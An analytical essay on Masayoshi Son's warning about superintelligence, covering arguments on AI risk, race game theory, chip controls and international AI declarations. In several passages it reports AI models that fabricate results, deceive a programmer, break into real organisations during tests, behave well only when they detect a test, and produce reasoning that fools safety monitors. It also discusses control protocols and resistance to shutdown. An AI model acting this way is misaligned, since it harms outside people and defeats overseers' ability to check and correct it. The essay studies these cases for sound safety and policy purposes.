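| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
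| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

OpenAI's models got worse with each release, going from 0% to 7% to 32%. GPT-5.5 usually gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so its clean record is due more to lack of skill than to restraint. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its output correctly described the results as fabricated.

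Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, and the two October reports disagree about why. Anthropic attributes this at least partly to better alignment training. AISI says the newer models may have behaved better only because they detected that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over outside tests. The possibility of a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of later Claude models.

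Other results support AISI's caution. The replays of the July case began with the attack already under way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued it, and only Opus 5.5 never did. When Anthropic re-created its own worst case, it found harmful conduct in about 30% of runs for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A model that scores 1% in one laboratory and 30% in another has improved, but nobody knows what it would do in a situation that neither laboratory thought of.

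Motivated reasoning also makes models harder to supervise. Companies often have one AI read another's reasoning and report anything suspicious. When Anthropic ran its newest monitors of this kind on the record of the Python case, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did reliably catch such behaviour.

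### The argument that no hands are right

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any company or government builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. On this view, Son's warning is worded wrongly, because there are no right hands. The argument has five main premises.

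1. Developers grow AI models by adjusting billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can read a model's aims from the numbers.
2. Training for good behaviour therefore produces aims that match what the developers wanted only in the situations the training covered.
3. A superintelligence with such aims would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive.
4. If its aims conflicted with people's survival, people would lose.
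5. Developers have to get this right the first time, because they could not correct a system that had already won.

The authors support the second premise with an example from evolution. Natural selection in effect trained our ancestors to eat food rich in energy, and the result was a taste for sweetness. Modern people satisfy that taste with sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted this outcome by watching early humans gather fruit.

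The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a 2025 review that this analogy is weak, because developers can examine a model's motives, test it in unusual situations and correct what they find, while evolution could do none of this with people. He also objected that the book moves too easily from imperfect aims to deadly ones, since most people have imperfect aims and most of them would not exterminate anyone.

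The July case supports parts of both positions. AISI wanted a model that would solve the exercise within limits, and Mythos 5 behaved as though its only goal was to solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict this kind of near miss. But solving the exercise was the task the model had been given, and Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task. In AISI's replays, a plain instruction to stop worked in 22 of 25 cases. That rate would be too low for a superintelligence, but the behavior was far from that of an AI with strange plans of its own.

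The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has a well-known reply to the premise about the Earth's resources. A superintelligence would have to give up very little to spare humanity, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and an AI that could build collectors in space would have almost as much energy without it. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. The small size of the sacrifice helps only if the AI cares about people at all. Christiano thinks a model trained on human writing probably would care a little. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would care about other things entirely, or about people in some distorted way that they would not enjoy.

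Critics doubt that people would end up in an open contest with something far better at strategy, science and persuasion, though few dispute that people would lose one. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) showed how a developer might get useful work out of a model it does not trust, by having a weaker but trusted model check the output and pass suspicious cases to people. This could work for systems somewhat more capable than today's, but it becomes less convincing as the gap in ability between the two models widens. It is a bad sign that Anthropic's monitors failed in the Python case, where the two models were fairly close in ability.

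Much depends on the claim that there is only one try. If capability jumps suddenly, the first system able to defeat humanity will be unlike anything its developers have tested. If it grows in steps, each model gives some warning about the next. The 2026 breaches are such warnings. In response, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour, and AISI stopped giving models internet access in these exercises. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that lessons from models too weak to defeat humanity may not apply to one that can. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which strengthens this reply because good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence about behaviour outside it.

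The conclusion requires all five premises. A reader who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion about 33%. With 95% for each, the result is 77%, and with 50% it is 3%. Yudkowsky has warned against this style of calculation because people tend to set the later numbers too low and forget other ways the same disaster could happen. The calculation still shows why well-informed people who differ only moderately on each step can reach very different conclusions. The certainty in the book's title seems unjustified, since serious replies exist to at least three of the premises. But nobody has refuted the argument, and a 33% risk would be intolerable for any other technology.

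Developers defend a narrower claim about their current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing, partly because of its experience with earlier models. A few weeks later, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

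### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can partly test Yudkowsky and Soares's second premise by training a model to behave well in one kind of situation and then checking how it behaves in another.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then put the model itself into fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Its misconduct fell to about zero, although the training had been about other people's choices. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it improved on that test but not in separate audits, apparently because it had just learned the answers.

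This is encouraging because it suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct generalizes further than training it on examples. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training can only produce a superficial imitation of what developers want.

However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Mythos 5, for example, had learned to say that attacking a stranger was wrong, but this did not carry over to the 30th hour of a difficult task. Lindsey was describing the usual result, while Kutasov and colleagues probably found one of the better methods.

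On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) said that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. This is true even of models whose work people can still check. A superintelligence's training would have to carry over to situations its trainers could not imagine, and nobody has shown how to do that.

### Why Son expects a superior AI to be kind

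Son has offered several reasons not to worry about this. On 5 December 2025, in Seoul, he made his goldfish comparison to South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. According to the Korean press, he said people should give up the idea of controlling and teaching AI and think about living in harmony with it. When Lee said he was somewhat worried, Son replied that people don't kill their pets, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to eat anyone because it doesn't need protein.

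The point about protein rules out only one motive for harming people. People rarely eat ants, but they pour concrete over anthills to build roads. A superintelligence might likewise want land for data centres, or the electricity that now heats houses.

Pets are a poor guide to how a more intelligent species treats others. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the world's mammals by weight, people about 36% and wild mammals about 4%. Dogs do well because people spent thousands of years breeding them to be likeable, and even a fortunate dog doesn't decide where it lives or whether it has puppies. Even if Son's comparison came true, most people might hate the result.

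His more serious reason is that great intelligence brings goodness. At SoftBank World in October 2024 he distinguished intelligence from wisdom, and said a wise superintelligence would find its reward in the happiness of others. There is little support for this in human history. In 1945 the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. Hermann Göring scored 138, higher than about 99% of people.

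Son was more practical in the Blackstone interview, where he said that technology combined with ethical guidance would solve AI's problems, according to nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026). This is a much better answer than the one he gave in Seoul, because ethical guidance is roughly what alignment researchers are trying to provide. It also implies that kindness does not come automatically. Its success depends on alignment research, for which Kutasov and Lindsey describe mixed results.

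Son's reassurances don't fit well with his warning. A superintelligence that was kind by nature would refuse to help a criminal, so it would hardly matter whose hands it was in. If it instead did whatever its holder wanted, the holder would matter a great deal, and we couldn't rely on its kindness for protection. Son can hold both views only if a superintelligence might turn out either kind or obedient, in which case someone has to make sure it turns out well.

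### Intelligence and goals

The standard objection to Son's hope comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In what he calls the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". The name compares intelligence and goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a system's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

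A chess program is a simple example. It looks ahead through millions of positions, scores each one and chooses the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will use the same search, just as skillfully, to try to get itself checkmated.

Bostrom added that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. An AI told to cure malaria and an AI told to count grains of sand would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Each therefore has a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown, even without malice. The July case is a milder example. Deceiving a programmer became useful to Mythos 5 once the permitted route had failed, though nobody had given it that goal.

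One reply to Bostrom's thesis comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a superintelligence might discover them, as it might discover new mathematics, and act on them. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that reason itself can show a person that other people's good matters as much as their own. But knowing a moral truth does not guarantee acting on it, since a swindler can understand perfectly well that fraud is wrong and still commit it. Bostrom also designed his thesis to withstand this reply. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, all of which an agent could have without caring about moral truth.

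Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to that definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), arguing that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass people is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on whether one's goals are worth having, while the claim that a superintelligence might pursue a foolish goal forever is only about skill at reaching goals. In their view, a machine that could do everything people can do could also reconsider its goals.

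This is a good point, but it is less reassuring than it seems. An agent that examines its goals has to judge them by some standard, and if its standards are bad too, reflection may only make it more consistent. A system that was superb at strategy and engineering but never questioned its purpose could also do great harm, even though it would not meet the strictest definitions of superintelligence.

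The most important reply in practice is that the thesis covers only which minds are possible, not how likely they are. A genius that wants only to count grains of sand may be possible, but companies train their models on human writing and then on examples of good conduct, which could make decent goals much more likely than they would be in a mind picked at random. The thesis therefore refutes Son's claim that a superior AI would be kind because it was superior, but leaves open whether developers can make one kind on purpose.

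### Where misuse and loss of control mix

Misuse and loss of control are easy to separate in theory, but many real cases will involve some of each. So far, the most common mixed case is one in which the people holding the model are careless. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reported that the same outside company built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models escaped their limits. It also reported OpenAI's subsequent disclosure that Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, had left some of its models online by mistake too. The people at these firms were about as well-meaning and expert as any in the industry, and none of them wanted to attack a stranger. The incidents resulted from carelessness combined with the models' own actions.

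Someone could also hand over control on purpose. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent built on an OpenAI model, and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted some threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. With a superintelligence, the same instruction would begin as misuse and quickly become loss of control, because the user could not stop it.

A stolen model is more worrying. A thief might remove its safeguards only to make it write ransomware, but such changes can also affect how the model behaves on other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. A gang running a stolen copy on rented computers would also lack the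 developer's monitors and filters, and might have no idea what the model was doing. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it first disclosed.

So criminals are the wrong hands both because of their intentions and because they are the least likely to notice that a model has stopped obeying them. An honest owner is more likely to notice but may still not. In the July case, AISI had a security team and full records of the model's reasoning, yet Mythos 5 acted against real people for about three days before anyone at the institute noticed.

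## Whether countries can build trust over AI

Keeping a model like Mythos 5 under control takes testing, and a country that fears losing a race will be reluctant to spend time on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would leave less time for alignment work, draw resources away from safety research and make developers more secretive. Son proposed that countries stop fighting one another and build trust. Whether that could work depends on the kind of contest they are in.

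### Two versions of the race

Suppose two countries, A and B, are both trying to build superintelligence. A careful country tests each model thoroughly before it builds the next, and a hasty one skips most of the tests and moves faster. The first number in each pair is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
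| A is hasty | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 2 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. Haste is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because A would still gain by being hasty even if it were certain that B would be careful.

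Now suppose that haste endangers everyone, because a superintelligence that escaped control would not stay in the country that built it. Both countries then lose 2 points whenever either is hasty.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A is hasty | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, scoring 3 instead of 2. Once both are careful, neither has a reason to change. But if A expects B to be hasty, A does better by being hasty as well, scoring 0 instead of −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A averages 4p − 1 by being careful and 2p by being hasty, so A does better by being careful when p is above one half.

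If the shared damage is d points instead of 2, the trust A needs is 1/d. Damage of 4 requires 25% and damage of 10 requires 10%, while for damage below 1 no amount of trust is enough. A government that takes the danger seriously can therefore have good reason to cooperate with a rival it mostly distrusts. A warning like Son's has some practical value for this reason, but only if both governments believe it. If B thinks the danger is slight, B will race, and then A does best to race too, however serious A thinks the danger is.

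Which table is right depends partly on whether the main danger is misuse or loss of control. An AI that nobody controls threatens both countries, as in the second table. If the winner keeps control and uses the AI against the loser, only the loser is harmed, and the first table is closer. Son's phrase about the wrong hands therefore fits the first table, where trust is useless, while his remark about humans fighting humans fits the second, where trust works.

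In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the common assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. They also warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs in payoff tables, a warning that also applies to the percentages above.

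Cooperation can survive even in the first game if the countries play it repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other cheats, and is hasty from then on. A country that cheats gains one point now but loses one in every later round, so it gains nothing on average if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. This is probably how many trade agreements last. But the first country to build a superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to punish, and then there would be no later rounds.

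People also race for reasons that the tables don't include. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and had a larger immediate payoff, but it gradually increased the risk to the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results and a model suggest that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. Governments have advisers and more time to think than participants in an experiment, but they also worry about falling behind.

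There are also more than two developers. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. If a country has five rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to be careful, the chance that all five are careful is 33%.

### How hostility affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known mathematical model of the race. Each team has a capability, c, which the model draws at random between zero and some maximum. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winning team's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

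A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower scores at most s − 0.3 by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. Overtaking is better for the follower if s is greater than 0.3/e, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below 0.3/e to stay in front.

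| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Each team's technology is the same in every row, and only how much the team would mind losing changes. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for Son's remedy, because less hostility between countries would make the winner's AI safer even if they never signed an agreement.

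In the model, teams are more careful if they know nobody's capability, not even their own. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know neither capability and averages 67% if they know both. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Additional teams can also raise the danger, especially if risk-taking affects the result more than skill does.

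By this measure, the situation in late 2026 is bad. Every lab can see from published test results roughly how good its rivals' public models are, and the leading labs are close together.

The model is simplified. Teams choose their safety level once, the winner takes everything, and nobody can bargain, merge or inspect a rival's work. Its result on information also concerns only capability, so it doesn't count against countries telling each other about their precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice with many rounds of development, in which safe developers spend resources on precautions and move more slowly. The gains and losses of each round matter more when the prize is distant. When it is only a few rounds away, developers who ignore safety tend to win it, and the prize is near if Son is right that superintelligence will arrive by 2028.

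### Keeping AI away from rivals

Someone in Washington could fully accept Son's warning and conclude that the United States should cooperate less with China. If the wrong hands are China's, the obvious policy is to keep the technology from China. Armstrong's model gives this some support, since a leader that is further ahead has more room to be careful.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese labs could also rent time on advanced chips in data centres abroad.

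A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). In early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls.

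The two countries are also in dispute over distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A lab with fewer chips has more reason to do this. One American official told Reuters that Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The chip rule and September's accusations are therefore parts of the same policy.

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to withhold, since very few companies can make the best ones. Export controls on them probably slow Chinese labs down, but are also likely to increase hostility. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a level of 0.6. If controls increased the lead by half, to 0.45, but doubled the enmity to 1, the level would fall to 0.45.

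A larger national lead may not make American labs much more cautious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and they are each other's closest rivals. Holding Moonshot back by six months doesn't give OpenAI six months for testing if Anthropic is right behind it. The argument that controls give labs more time for safety works only if the American labs also stop racing one another.

### Deterrence by sabotage

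*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain rivals that hardly depends on trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project without waiting to see which happened, and a country that expects this has no reason to make a sudden bid for dominance.

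*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden tampering that spoils a training run. If that failed, a rival could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities so an attack would kill fewer people. It combines deterrence with tight control of chips and model weights, to keep both from terrorists.

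In the first table, sabotage would reduce the 4 points that a country gets by being hasty alone. If the country expected to lose its data centres and end up with 2 points, it would prefer to be careful alongside a careful rival, even if neither trusted the other.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack first, over something a rival may be about to achieve. Governments have usually found attacking first a much harder decision, partly because the target can hit back.

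Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could not reliably see what they were supposed to deter. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better training method. Even good spies would often be wrong. If there were a 5% chance each year that a rival made a real bid for superintelligence, and spies noticed 80% of real bids but raised a false alarm in 10% of the other years, only about 30% of alarms would be true. A country that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that was not a bid for superintelligence.

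Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that critics should compare deterrence with the real alternatives, and they have a point. Major powers can already hack each other's data centres, and would surely consider it if they felt threatened, whether or not anyone had written a theory about it. But the theory needs a line that everyone recognises, and AI is crossing the most plausible one gradually. The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help doubled in seven months, and it is hard to say at what point a rival should attack.

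MAIM seems more useful as a description of how an AI race could end in war than as a plan for preventing war. Its best practical suggestion is that governments tell each other in advance which threats they would consider intolerable.

### Checking an agreement

The history of arms control suggests that agreements between distrustful governments need inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The United States and the Soviet Union still distrusted each other when they signed the 1987 treaty eliminating their medium-range nuclear missiles, but that treaty let each side post inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories, and it led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles.

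For AI, inspectors would probably begin with chips. They would count the advanced chips leaving the factory, record which data centres received them, and visit to check that the chips were still there. They would then have to find out what the chips were doing without copying a company's secrets.

Yonadav Shavit described a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which doesn't reveal the copy but would expose any later change to it. The inspectors then repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals on a computer both sides trust and check whether the results match. If the developer had faked 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time.

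In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), written for RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that countries could eventually use six largely independent methods to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. A country trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But much of the hardware does not exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a government determined to get round it.

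Armstrong's result on information suggests that inspectors might make the race worse if they reported how advanced a rival's models were. A good monitoring device would therefore report only whether the developer had kept to the rules.

The rules could be drastic. In late 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a realistic speed, 1,000 such chips would reach the training limit in about a month. A government could hide 16 chips, but they would need five years to reach the limit.

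A limit on training runs would not cover some kinds of progress. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the limit would have to fall over time. A developer might also improve an existing model by letting it run longer on each problem, or by running many copies together. Counting chips would be most reliable for detecting a large new training run, which is also the hardest activity to hide.

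Good verification raises p in the second table, because a country can be more confident that its rival is careful if it would soon find out otherwise. Son may therefore have the order wrong when he asks countries to build trust so they can control the threat. The missile treaty suggests that inspections can come before trust, which may never develop.

### What the Kyoto Vision commits countries to

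The one-page declaration that Kratsios launched beside Son is about how to fund and organise science, and none of the accounts of it mentions a safeguard against misuse or loss of control. The closest commitment in EcoPortal's *EE. UU. y otros 16 países respaldan la Visión de Kioto* (2026) is a promise to uphold research integrity, including transparency, reproducible results and recognition for experiments that find nothing.

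The endorsing countries are Argentina, Bulgaria, Chile, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, France and Canada are not among them, and IANS noted that India is also absent.

The text has three parts. In the first, governments support more varied ways of paying for research, such as prizes, quick grants and long-term awards. In the second, they pledge to give researchers more access to Super Intelligence tools, data, computing and experimental facilities. In the third, they promise more support and freedom for students and young scientists. South Korea's science ministry took the text as a reason to speed up discovery and technology-led growth, according to 정.

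The pledge on access is the only part that relates to Son's warning, but it would give more people powerful AI, some of it connected to laboratories that run experiments by themselves. That could be very good for medicine. It might also help a novice get past the practical laboratory work, where chatbots gave little measurable help in 2025, so the pledge would have been a natural place to say who should not have access.

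Stephen Curry, writing for the Research on Research Institute, called the document "sensible, if rather innocuous" and pointed out that it commits the signatories to nothing specific. His main complaint in *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold* (2026) is about *Science: A New Golden Age*, the much longer American policy paper on which the document relies. He found that paper openly nationalistic and noted that it leaves out what science gains from international collaboration.

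*Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026) has a chapter called "Securing U.S. Dominance in Critical and Emerging Technologies". In July, Kratsios warned in testimony published by the House Science Committee (2026) that America could not take its "technological dominance" for granted now that it was no longer the only scientific superpower. A government that seeks dominance can still agree to limit a shared danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. But a foreign minister who reads that chapter title will not take the declaration mainly as an offer of trust.

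In an essay that Huxiu (2026) republished, the Chinese commentator Zhu Yanmei described the American paper as the end of "science without borders" and predicted that the United States and its allies would increasingly write the rules for technology among themselves. Zhu doesn't speak for any government, but the second player in the table would reason in roughly this way before deciding to be hasty.

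European objections were mostly about academic freedom. The American paper proposes sending less research money through universities, relying less on peer review and giving politicians more influence over what scientists study, according to Rønning (2026), in *Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ*. Germany's main research funding body said it would watch closely for any effect on universities' independence. Annelin Eriksen, head of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters, urged Norway not to join. The Norwegian government had not decided by late October, and the White House had said Norway could join later.

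On 21 October, less than three weeks after Kyoto, a conference in Beijing adopted a rival text, the Beijing Science Declaration. The International Science Council organised the conference with several Chinese state bodies. The declaration promises an open and cooperative system of world science and the development of responsible AI, according to Beijing Youth Daily (2026). It also discusses risks from AI, but Zuo Fang (2026), who took part in the consultation on the text, lists mainly risks to research, such as threats to integrity, reliable knowledge and public trust. The declaration was issued in the name of scientists, officials and others at the conference, so it is not a treaty between governments.

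### The declarations of November

Three more appeals for international action followed within a month, and all of them dealt with safety more directly.

| Initiative | Who has joined | Who is absent | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Vision, 4 October | 17 countries, including the US, Japan and the UK | China, India, France, Canada | Nothing specific |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | The US, China, Google, Meta | Promises without deadlines or common risk limits |
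| UN framework, 23 November | Nobody yet | No text to sign | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Nobody yet | No text to sign, but the US and China are both in the G20 | Nothing yet |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the most substantial effort so far. Its signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Each signer can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The alerts are more useful, because with them other labs could have checked their own tests for the same mistakes sooner after the breaches of 2026. Sharing alerts would work much better if Google, which had a breach of its own, took part.

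António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Nearly every country belongs to the UN, so this is the only one of these efforts that could include everyone. But Guterres cannot force governments to agree, and Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will also have to leave most of the work to a successor.

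Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact a week after Guterres spoke. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain plans to pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes India and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. That membership makes the G20 a sensible place to try. In September, the White House published a consensus statement from the group's innovation ministers, which suggests that members can still agree on some wording about technology. But G20 statements are not legally binding, and any wording that both the United States and China accept may require little of them.

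The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty allows countries to exempt activities that protect their national security, the area in which governments would be most likely to use a superintelligence against one another.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States already cooperates on AI with countries it trusts. It signed a technology agreement with South Korea in October 2025, and the White House lists a similar memorandum with Finland from October 2026. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Both the United States and China are willing to cooperate in settings they lead.

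Direct agreement between the United States and China is rare and modest. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement matters because a mistake in that decision could kill millions, but it doesn't provide for inspections, and neither country was planning to give the decision to a machine. Talks in July 2026 did not settle the dispute over distillation, and four months later the United States introduced the new chip rule.

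The two governments are therefore a long way from the inspections that a limit on training would need. They could start with something that requires much less trust. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They remained enemies, but neither wanted the other to mistake an accident for an attack.

AI now creates the same problem. In 2026 American models broke into real organisations during tests, and their developers sometimes took days or weeks to notice. If the next target is a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing will see an intrusion from an American lab that looks like the work of American spies. A hotline and a promise to use it would help even if neither side trusted the other with superintelligence.

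## Whether to slow development or speed it up

Governments need months to negotiate even a hotline, and the labs keep building stronger models in the meantime. Slowing the labs down would give diplomats more time, but Son opposed it in the Blackstone interview, a podcast released about ten days after the Kyoto speech.

### What Son told Blackstone

The interview may be older than the warning, so it is not good evidence that Son retreated from what he said in Kyoto. He gives his age in it as 69, according to 华尔街见闻. He was 68 on 24 June, when The News International's *‘Blasphemy against AI’* (2026) reported on his shareholders' meeting, and his birthday is 11 August. Blackstone therefore recorded the interview between that birthday and 13 October, when nextbigwhat posted the video.

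His exact words are also uncertain. 华尔街见闻 published them in Chinese translation, and nextbigwhat's summary credits him with forecasts about healthcare and education that the Chinese account attributes to Stephen Schwarzman, Blackstone's chairman. Both accounts agree about the slowdown.

The interviewer reminded Son that OpenAI had said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed. Son disagreed with OpenAI, the company in which he has invested most. He compared AI to cars, whose drivers may not drink, must stop at red lights and must keep to their side of the road, and he wanted similar rules and manners for AI. He said that technology would defend against cyberattacks and that developers would teach agents which acts are bad, so that the agents became kind as well as powerful.

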